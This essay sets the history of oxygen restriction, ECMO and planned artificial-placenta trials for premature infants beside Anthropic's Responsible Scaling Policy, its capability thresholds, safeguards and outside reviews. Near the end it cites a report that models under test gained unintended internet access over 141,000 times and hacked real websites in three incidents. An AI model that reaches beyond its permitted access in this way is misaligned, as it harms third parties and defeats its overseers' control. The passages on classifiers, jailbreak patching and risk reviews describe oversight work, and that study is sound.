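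Establishing the cause took 12 years. Silverman, in *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977), counts more than 50 proposed causes, only four of which researchers tested in prospective trials. His own hospital gave the hormone ACTH to 31 infants with early signs of the disease, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another hospital that did not use it, six of seven such infants went blind. When doctors ran a randomised trial, about a third of the infants on ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of the controls. Roughly three quarters of early cases turned out to heal without treatment. Critics of early ECMO studies feared the same error of crediting a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it.

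Many doctors and nurses also doubted that restricting oxygen was safe. When an early trial in Washington gave some infants less oxygen, a few of the older nurses turned it up at night because they were sure the babies would otherwise die.

### The trial of 1953

Eighteen American hospitals began a larger trial, the Cooperative Study, in July 1953. Some doctors thought the trial immoral because the evidence against oxygen was already strong, while others feared that infants given less would die or suffer brain damage. To limit both risks, the planners assigned a third of the infants to the routine treatment and the rest to "curtailed" oxygen for the first three months. If deaths in the two groups were similar, every infant enrolled in the remaining nine months would get curtailed oxygen.

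| | Routine oxygen | Curtailed oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Over 50% oxygen for 28 days | Only when an infant needed it, up to 50% |
| Scarring eye disease, whole study | 12 of 53 (23%) | 35 of 533 (7%) |
| Deaths, infants enrolled in the first three months | 15 of 68 (22%) | 36 of 144 (25%) |

The trial left little doubt that prolonged oxygen caused most of the blindness, but its evidence on deaths was much weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality with curtailed oxygen runs from 9 percentage points lower to 15 points higher.

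The trial also enrolled only infants who had survived for 48 hours. The planners reasoned that earlier deaths would provide no information about eye disease, and that nurses would accept restrictions more readily once the most dangerous period had passed. Neonatology on the Web reports that 634 other infants in the same weight range died at these hospitals before 48 hours, and 166 enrolled infants died later. About four fifths of the deaths (634 of 800) therefore fell outside the trial, and they came at the age when lack of oxygen is most dangerous. Harry Gordon pointed out the problem in a 1957 letter, but few doctors took notice.

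### The 40% ceiling

The trial found that the risk of eye disease rose with the number of days on oxygen, and that any concentration above that of ordinary air carried some risk. Hospitals nevertheless adopted a limit on concentration. In April 1954, five months before the trial reported, New York City's health department advised hospitals to give premature infants oxygen only as needed and never above 40%. Its advisory committee had voted for an exception for infants struggling to breathe, but the department left the exception out of its memorandum.

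In a small trial published the next month, doctors at Bellevue Hospital in New York proposed the same ceiling. Their low-oxygen group received 50% oxygen from tanks, which mixed with air in the incubator to give an average of 38%, and none of the group's 28 survivors had scarring. Their figure therefore reflected what their equipment happened to deliver, and they had not compared it with other concentrations. Twelve of 40 infants on low oxygen died, compared with nine of 45 on high oxygen. The difference could easily be chance, but a trial this small would detect a true 50% increase in deaths only about one time in eight.

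The biochemist Everett Kinsey, who had presented the Cooperative Study's results, objected that there was little evidence for any critical concentration. He wanted doctors to limit how long infants spent on oxygen. Neonatology on the Web describes how health departments across the US repeated the 40% figure anyway. Lawsuits over blindness then gave hospitals another reason to stay below 40%.

### Estimating the deaths

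Signs of harm from restricting oxygen appeared within a few years. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, the share of premature infants who died in their first week rose from 8% in 1944–1948, when nearly all received plenty of oxygen, to 13% in 1954–1958. A British study of children aged six to eight found that those given oxygen for longer as infants had less cerebral palsy but more eye disease. *Oxygen for the Newborn* gives cerebral palsy rates of 17.4% among infants who had less than two days of oxygen and 5.8% among those who had more than ten, with eye disease rates of 8.7% and 21.7% in the same groups. According to Neonatology on the Web, this pattern appeared only in the 194 children born before 31 weeks. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the infants may have contributed.

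In 1973 the British physiologist Kenneth Cross tried to estimate how many newborns had died because oxygen was restricted to prevent blindness. Death rates among newborns in England and Wales had been falling along a smooth curve for decades. From the early 1950s, deaths on the first day of life stayed above that curve, while deaths over the next six days continued to follow it. Cross attributed the gap, over 700 deaths a year, to oxygen restriction, and calculated that some 16 babies may have died for each child saved from blindness. Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, put the total since 1950 at more than 20,000 deaths in England and Wales and 150,000 in the US.

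Bolton and Cross had some evidence that restricting oxygen had caused the extra deaths. In New York the death rate had stopped falling only among small babies, and the effect was stronger in the city, whose health department had restricted oxygen early, than in the rest of the state. But they calculated their totals by assuming that deaths would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate for two decades, and a small error in that rate becomes a large one over that time. They also counted American deaths from 1950, although most American hospitals restricted oxygen only after the trial reported in September 1954.

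Silverman adds that hospitals had begun giving newborns new drugs against infection at about the same time, and some of these later proved dangerous to premature infants. The drugs could also explain why the excess deaths were among small babies, but they fit the timing less well, since harmful drugs should have raised deaths later in the first week too. According to *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care*, a pooled analysis of five early trials found that restricting oxygen reduced eye disease without raising mortality. The largest trial, the Cooperative Study, left out the first two days of life. Restriction probably did kill many infants, but the estimates are too rough to support a figure of 16 deaths for each child saved from blindness.

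### Adjusting the dose to the infant

Doctors stopped using the 40% ceiling in the 1960s, when they became able to measure oxygen in small samples of arterial blood. They found that many infants with respiratory distress were short of oxygen while breathing that concentration, and that some needed far more, so they began to set the dose by the level in the blood. But a safe upper level was hard to find. In a study of 719 infants that began in 1969, those with scarring had the same average blood oxygen as those without.

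Between 2005 and 2010, researchers enrolled infants born before 28 weeks in large randomised trials of two target ranges for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. *Retinopathy of prematurity* compares the results of three of these trials.

| Trial | Deaths, target 85–89% | Deaths, target 91–95% | Severe eye disease, target 85–89% | Severe eye disease, target 91–95% |
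|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 19.9% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| BOOST II | 23.1% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| COT | 16.6% | 15.3% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

The death rates in BOOST II come from an unplanned analysis, and COT alone showed no clear difference. The pooled data from five trials are more reliable. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* gives a relative risk of death of 1.17 with the lower target (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.31). If 16 in every 100 infants would die with the higher target, about three more would die with the lower one. Serious bowel disease was also more common with the lower target. The trials' main measure combined death with major disability and did not differ significantly between the two targets, so a doctor who looked only at that result would have missed the extra deaths.

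The eye disease that the lower oxygen target prevented was also largely treatable. In BOOST II, more infants assigned to the higher target needed eye treatment, but *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* reports no significant difference in blindness. As eye treatment improved, the case for restricting oxygen weakened.

Doctors disagree about how much oxygen to give in the first minutes of life. *How consistent are recent neonatal resuscitation guidelines?* reports that American and European guidance allows a starting concentration anywhere from 30% to 100% for preterm infants, while guidance from Australia and New Zealand suggests 21% to 30%. One approach is to adjust the concentration every 30 seconds until the infant reaches the target saturation, and this quick feedback makes the starting concentration matter less.

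### Limits on patients, dose and risk

The age limit for ECMO decides who gets the treatment. A limit on dose lets everyone have some, but a 40% ceiling on oxygen could still be as deadly as a refusal for an infant who needed 80%. Such a limit is safe only if the dose that works is lower than the dose that harms. Doctors in the 1950s could not tell whether it was. They had no practical way to measure oxygen in the blood, so they controlled the oxygen in the incubator. They also judged the policy mainly by eye disease, while many of the deaths it may have caused came in the first two days of life, which the main trial had excluded.

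A limit based on estimated risk can account for a baby's sex, growth and place of birth as well as its gestational age, and it can leave borderline decisions to the parents. Someone has to state how much risk is too much, as BAPM did. Estimating the risk also requires recent results from treated patients, which are scarcest for the babies at highest risk.

AI developers can use all three kinds of limit, as trusted access, request filters and risk thresholds. A filter resembles the oxygen ceiling because developers can count the dangerous requests it blocks much more easily than the useful work it prevents. They would have to measure both to judge whether the filter does more good than harm.

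## The artificial placenta and the choice of first patients

Doctors limited ECMO and oxygen after treating enough infants to see the harm, but the teams developing artificial placentas must choose their first patients without that experience. They want to help infants born before about 28 weeks, for whom the heparin in ordinary ECMO is too dangerous. Their devices connect to the umbilical cord and oxygenate the blood, as the placenta does, while the lungs stay full of fluid.

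The idea of an artificial placenta is older than neonatal ECMO. *The artificial womb on trial* describes an experiment, published in 1958, on seven human fetuses too immature to survive. Björn Westin and colleagues put tubes in the umbilical vessels, oxygenated the blood and kept the fetuses alive for 5 to 12 hours. Later attempts ran into spasm of the umbilical vessels, infection, clots and heart failure.

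### Two designs

A fetus's blood mostly bypasses the lungs through openings that close after birth. Both main designs keep these openings from closing by holding blood oxygen low and giving the drug prostaglandin E1. The team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia aimed for an arterial oxygen pressure of 20 to 30 millimetres of mercury, which is normal for a fetus. In a newborn, a pressure below 40 for two hours was one of the Michigan criteria for ECMO.

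*An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb* (Partridge, Davey and colleagues, 2017) describes the Philadelphia design. Surgeons connect the two umbilical arteries to an oxygenator with almost no resistance, and the blood returns through the umbilical vein. The fetus's heart drives the blood round the circuit, so no pump is needed. The lamb lies in a sealed bag of warm artificial amniotic fluid, which it breathes and swallows. Fresh fluid flows through the bag continuously to prevent infection.

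The Michigan device uses a pump to draw blood from the jugular vein and return it through the umbilical vein. The infant lies in an ordinary incubator with a tube in the windpipe, and doctors fill the lungs with perfluorocarbon, an inert liquid. The device can be started after birth, unlike the Philadelphia system, which takes the fetus straight from the womb. Spencer and Mychaliska describe seven premature lambs that the team first put on ventilators. All seven deteriorated within 80 minutes. The device brought their blood gases back to target within an hour and supported them for 70 hours.

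Both designs avoid ventilator pressure, one of the suspected causes of bleeding in the brain, and neither uses the carotid artery. The Philadelphia design doesn't use the jugular vein either, but the Michigan design does, so it could still obstruct blood draining from the brain.

Neither the Philadelphia team nor the Michigan laboratory has eliminated heparin. A small, heparin-coated circuit helped the Philadelphia team use less of it than in ordinary ECMO, and they held the clotting time at 150 to 180 seconds, slightly below the usual ECMO target of 180 to 200. The Michigan laboratory's nitric oxide coating can release the gas for up to 20 days, but all current systems still thin the blood throughout the body, according to a US Food and Drug Administration briefing document (FDA, 2023).

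Spencer and Mychaliska cite a discouraging precedent in humans. Doctors supported three premature infants with an earlier circuit that returned blood through the umbilical vein. The infants lived for ten, three and two days with good oxygen levels, but all died of bleeding complications. Four infants born at or near term later did well on a similar circuit.

### The lamb experiments

A sheep pregnancy lasts about 145 days. The table gives results from the Michigan and Philadelphia groups and from a joint Australian and Japanese group that uses a design similar to Philadelphia's.

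| Group | Lambs | Age at start | Time supported | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5 | 130–135 days | Over 24 hours | No bleeding inside the skull |
| Philadelphia | 5 | 105–108 days | 25–28 days | Stable circulation, normal growth |
| Philadelphia | 3 | 115–120 days | 20–28 days | Stable circulation, normal growth |
| Philadelphia, smallest lambs | 5 | 85–96 days | 4–7 days | All died after severe fluid build-up |
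| Australia and Japan | 8 | 95 days | 5 days (7 of 8 lambs) | White matter injury in one, after a blocked catheter |
| Australia and Japan, lambs with inflammation | 10 | 95 days | 5 days (8 of 10 lambs) | White matter injury in three |

The Philadelphia team sectioned the brains of five of the eight lambs in its longer experiments and found no haemorrhage. This is weak evidence, partly because five brains are so few that the 95% confidence interval for the haemorrhage rate is 0% to 52%, but mainly because lambs differ from humans. The germinal matrix, the fragile tissue that bleeds in premature infants, is near its largest in humans at 25 weeks. In lambs it matures at about 70 days of gestation, so these lambs no longer had the fragile tissue when the experiments began. Partridge and colleagues state that sheep cannot be used to assess the risk of intracranial haemorrhage. They add that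 the device might reduce that risk by avoiding ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure.

The lambs also left the device at a much later stage of development than an infant would. A lamb that starts at 107 days and stays for four weeks comes out at 135 days, close to term. An infant who starts at 24 weeks would come out at 28 weeks after the same four weeks, still needing intensive care and at risk of a bleed.

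Using younger lambs creates a different mismatch. Lambs of 105 days have lungs like those of an infant born at 23 or 24 weeks, but weigh about twice as much. Lambs as small as the infants are far less mature, and in the Philadelphia experiments they could not tolerate the flow through the circuit. However, *Artificial placenta support of extremely preterm ovine fetuses* (Usuda, Ikeda and colleagues, 2023), from the Australian and Japanese group, reports better results at this size, with support for up to 14 days, although the lambs' bodies and organs grew less than normal.

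Pigs have an umbilical cord more like a human's than lambs do, but the results in pigs were worse. In Toronto, fetal pigs averaging about 740 grams survived for an average of 11 hours without a pump and 46 hours with one. Baboons are closer to humans in other respects, but the FDA notes that at the relevant stage they weigh under 500 grams, and their hearts are too small to push blood through the circuit.

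### Plans for human trials

As of December 2026, no group appears to have begun a human trial of these newer systems. The most definite plans come from a team in Barcelona, whose *An Artificial Placenta Experimental System in Sheep* (Eixarch, Illa and colleagues, 2023) reported survival for up to a week. By July 2026 the team had reached 21 days, with survival for 13 months after birth and good brain development, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). In November, El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) reported that the team's spin-off company, Fetalife, was preparing a first human trial. The trial may not be close, since the project's leaders said on the radio in September that they expected a first human test in two or three years (Onda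 Cero, *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos*, 2026).

Matt Kemp, who leads the Australian work, is more cautious and puts clinical use at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). Routine use comes well after a first trial, so the two forecasts need not conflict. The timing of trials in Philadelphia and Michigan is unclear. In 2022 the Michigan team still needed a smaller circuit that would not cause clots.

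### The FDA meeting of September 2023

On 19 September 2023 the FDA asked its Pediatric Advisory Committee how a first trial should work. The committee discussed four questions but did not vote. *Clinical Considerations for Evaluating Benefit Versus Risk for Artificial Womb Technology* (Massaro, 2023) set out the legal test. A trial that exposes a child to more than a small risk must normally offer that same child a prospect of direct benefit, not just produce knowledge that might help later infants. The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good as with existing treatment.

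In its briefing document, the FDA asks for animal evidence that organs keep growing and maturing, and that lungs develop better than those of animals on ventilators. It also asks for animals whose germinal matrix matures as a human's does, a condition the sheep do not meet. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Pediatric Advisory Committee* (2023), the panel agreed that no animal was a perfect model but did not settle how long the animal experiments should last. The FDA can let a small early trial go ahead with some questions open if further animal work would add little. The first direct evidence on bleeding will probably have to come from infants.

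Choosing the right comparison is just as hard, because survival under existing care varies between hospitals. Mercurio (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for a First-in-Human Trial of Artificial Womb Technology*, gave the panel figures for babies born at 22 weeks and admitted to intensive care. In Canada 32% survived, compared with 13 of 14 at one Japanese children's hospital. A device that saved half of such babies would raise survival in Canada but lower it sharply at the Japanese hospital. Mercurio asked whether other hospitals should copy the best ones before trying an artificial womb. The panel wanted recent results from the hospitals that would run the trial.

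Past results can still mislead, as they did when doctors overestimated how many infants would die without ECMO. Randomisation would solve that problem but needs many more patients. *Ethical reflections on organizing the first human trial of artificial womb technologies* (2024) argues that a randomised trial might never recruit enough infants to give an answer, and would then have exposed the infants who did enrol to risk for nothing.

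### Starting with the infants most likely to die

Mercurio reports that *Ethical challenges in first-in-human trials of the artificial placenta and artificial womb* (Kukora, Mychaliska and Weiss, 2023) recommends beginning a trial with infants at very high risk, such as those with less than a 20% predicted chance of survival. If that went well, researchers would move on to infants with a 20 to 50% chance and compare the device with conventional care.

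The argument is that these infants have the least to lose. Mercurio's slides give survival estimates for three groups of babies, based on American births between 2006 and 2012. The last column is based on the assumption that the device would save 30% of each group.

| Baby | Predicted survival with existing care | Stage of the trial | Change in survivors per 100 babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, 22 weeks, 500 g, no steroids before birth | 15% | First | 15 more |
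| Girl, 22 weeks, 500 g, steroids | 37% | Second | 7 fewer |
| Girl, 23 weeks, 650 g, steroids | 60% | Neither | 30 fewer |

A mediocre device could therefore help the first baby and badly harm the third. The two 22-week babies are in different stages, so a minimum or maximum gestational age would be a crude way to choose patients. But the estimates are old, and a hospital that now saves 40% of babies like the first would have no reason to put him in the first stage.

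The weakness of this plan is that the device probably works worst in the smallest infants. The FDA's *Minutes of the Pediatric Advisory Committee (PAC)* (2023) record a warning from Mike Seed of the Toronto group that younger and smaller patients would be harder to support. The Philadelphia team proposed starting at 23 to 25 weeks and expected more risk and less benefit before 22 or 23 weeks. If the first few infants died, nobody would know whether the device had failed or the infants had been too small or too ill for any treatment. Doctors might then abandon a device that would have worked at 25 weeks.

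Dutch doctors and nurses raised the same objection in interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Design of First-In-Human Trials* (de Boer, Krom and colleagues, 2025). They thought the patients whose enrollment was easiest to justify ethically would give the weakest evidence. The study included 46 health professionals as well as parents who had faced an extremely premature birth. Participants did not agree on who should go first, but they did agree that starting human trials now would be "going too fast".

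If the artificial placenta were first tried on the infants with the worst prognoses, researchers would learn more from a survival than from a death. Bartlett's first nine ECMO patients had all seemed certain to die, and the survival of three was reason enough to continue. Starting with such patients is therefore defensible, provided that researchers don't conclude from early deaths that the device would fail in infants with better prognoses.

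The design also affects which infants can be the first patients. The Michigan team can examine an infant after birth and estimate the risk before deciding, although by then a ventilator may have injured the lungs. The Philadelphia team must decide before birth, with less information. Its method also requires a caesarean, which the mother might not otherwise need. Spencer and Mychaliska cite a study in which mothers had complications during 63.5% of caesareans at 24 to 25 weeks and 30.8% at 26 to 27 weeks.

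### Consent

Parents would often have to decide during premature labour, which Mercurio describes as a time of fear, exhaustion, urgency and pain. According to the FDA's briefing document, they may also feel pressure to agree, or may mistake an experiment for treatment that doctors expect to work. Choosing the infants with the worst prospects adds to the pressure, because parents who expect their baby to die have little reason to refuse anything.

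The same parents already make life-and-death decisions about ordinary intensive care, so distress alone can't rule out consent. The panel thought a sound consent process was possible. It suggested giving early information to women at high risk of premature birth, and giving families an adviser independent of the research team. These steps would help more with planned deliveries than with sudden ones. They also don't settle whose permission doctors would need to take an infant off the device, a question Mercurio raised.

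### When to stop

The FDA expects a first trial to treat one infant at a time. The panel suggested reviewing deaths, growth, bleeding, clots and infections before enrolling the next infant. It also wanted researchers to follow the children's mental development, but without delaying enrolment until those results were in. Early tests can predict later impairment poorly. Mercurio cites a study of very small newborns in which 39% had significant cognitive impairment at 20 months but only 16% did at eight years.

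Some panellists advised against stopping the trial over isolated events, since extremely premature infants often have serious complications under ordinary care. The Dutch professionals wanted rules fixed in advance for stopping the trial and for moving an individual infant back to conventional treatment.

With so few patients, any rule for stopping the trial will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 30% of the infants would have a severe brain bleed under ordinary care, and that the device doubles this to 60%. A rule that ends the trial if at least three of the first four infants have a bleed would have a 48% chance of stopping this device, and an 8% chance of stopping one that added no risk. Lowering the threshold to two infants would raise those chances to 82% and 35%.

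## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Researchers planning artificial placenta trials can base their stopping rules on decades of data about premature infants, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before there was any harm to learn from. The policy, published in September 2023, was the first of its kind and set capability thresholds for the company's models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026.

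Anthropic has since treated one threshold as crossed because it could not show otherwise, and declared another met. It did not pause either time, and between the two decisions it withdrew its implied promise to pause.

### If-then commitments

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3, for more capable models, required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights. When it announced a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

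Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It expected to need their help because some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by hostile states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The policy implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass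 a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also had to test its models often enough to notice a threshold approaching. The 2023 version required tests every three months, with a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's online log of policy changes (2026) lists several lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which can make a model look safer than it is. In one field, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it had no reliable way to predict what a larger model could do. The company judged that these lapses had created little risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months.

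### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

The first threshold to matter in practice was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it either showed that the model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to remain appropriate or applied the ASL-3 safeguards. A model that might have crossed the threshold therefore needed the stronger safeguards.

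Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first such model. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

Part of the evidence came from a trial of whether the models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with the two models, describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards.

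| Group | Average score for the plan |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% |

People using Opus 4 thus scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. The groups were so small that the true ratio could be much higher or lower. Someone with a good plan for a weapon may also fail to make it in the laboratory. The trial gave Anthropic good reason to worry about Opus 4, but it could not show that the model would enable an attack.

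The company applied ASL-3 anyway. Its plans from October 2024 describe four layers of defence against misuse. Access controls would set different restrictions for vetted users and the public. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring would follow, and staff would patch any jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) they learned of. Separate security measures would make the weights harder to steal.

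Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but relaxing a standard days before it first applies makes the commitment look weaker, whatever the merits of the change.

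Anthropic also missed a flaw in its safeguards for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated that risk as low. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release Opus 4 only because stronger safeguards were in place, so failures in those safeguards matter as much as errors in measuring the model's ability.

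### Why the thresholds were hard to apply

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that capability levels fixed in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Quick tests of biological knowledge are useful while models fail them, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to help much with a weapon. Once a model passes, the test no longer provides reassurance, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since making a weapon takes far more than answering questions. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily.

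Laboratory trials come closer to measuring the danger itself. Anthropic supported an extensive one but reported that the results were still ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how a trial of this kind can produce ambiguous results. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7% of the internet group (roughly five) completed the core tasks.

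So few people finished that this comparison could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data were therefore consistent with AI being a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

The results appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic says this is a general problem with such studies, which take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The death rates that doctors used to justify ECMO also went out of date, but that took years and happened because ordinary care improved, not because the infants changed.

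Thresholds for AI research were no easier to apply. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), an outside tester, had similar trouble with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. To judge what the model could not yet do, METR also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

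When in doubt, Anthropic had assumed the threshold was crossed. This worked for biological weapons because ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. The same assumption would be much harder to act on at a level where the required safeguards did not exist, since the only cautious choice would be to stop. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of the report's security levels, meant to withstand the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

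### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The table summarises the main changes as Williams and Freund describe them.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied pause | No such commitment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Commitment, subject to the exception for competitors | Recommendation for the whole industry |
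| Model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher | Written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No threshold at this ability |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards without weakening any already in place. The fourth row is the most awkward, because Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out, leaving only a much higher threshold for AI research. The company did not stop examining the danger, though, since it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models.

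The new policy also omitted radiological and nuclear weapons, and no longer mentioned cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason for these omissions. Later that year, it restricted the release of Claude Mythos, mainly because of concern about cyberattacks.

A Risk Report must cover every model that the public can use, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. The Roadmap lists public safety goals, such as new research on information security. Anthropic can miss these goals without breaking the policy,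 but it must report its progress.

### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is plausible, but any company in a race can make it, and if they all do, none will stop.

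The second defence is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were still below a threshold, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. Declaring a threshold crossed could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Removing that penalty makes an honest declaration easier, but it also means that a declaration has fewer consequences.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, including if competitors did not make similar commitments. He acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic could revise the policy if competitors did not follow, but they blame the company for not correcting that impression.

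Their verdict, written for the research institute GovAI, is mixed. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Breaking such a commitment would have exposed a company to public scrutiny and perhaps government action, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have spurred others to act. Disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifying release is unlikely to have the same effect.

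They came to a more favourable view by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which they already considered unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more information. They preferred the third option, but warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. And they thought a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

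Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies need to slow down. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This is a much weaker assurance than the old policy gave, because it depends on the company's general view of AI instead of on whether a particular model has a stated ability.

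### Who checks the company's judgement

Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". It sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. One Roadmap goal, for example, was to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the two sets of results itself and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

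Outside reviews have become more common, and some have been critical. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither.

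A larger METR study followed in November, with access to far more internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is understandable, but readers cannot check conclusions that depend on the missing evidence.

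The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the report's conclusions. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also ask for a review. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, it had not asked for one of the August report.

A company's report can only include problems that the company has noticed. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that during one set of tests Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by problems at OpenAI. Mowshowitz still welcomes the reports because they disclose much that the company could have kept private. He also thinks Anthropic has made sensible decisions about what to release, but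 he no longer expects it to follow its thresholds to the letter. He thinks Anthropic would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 confirmed that the company remains free to pause, though nothing requires it to, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

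Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold for AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

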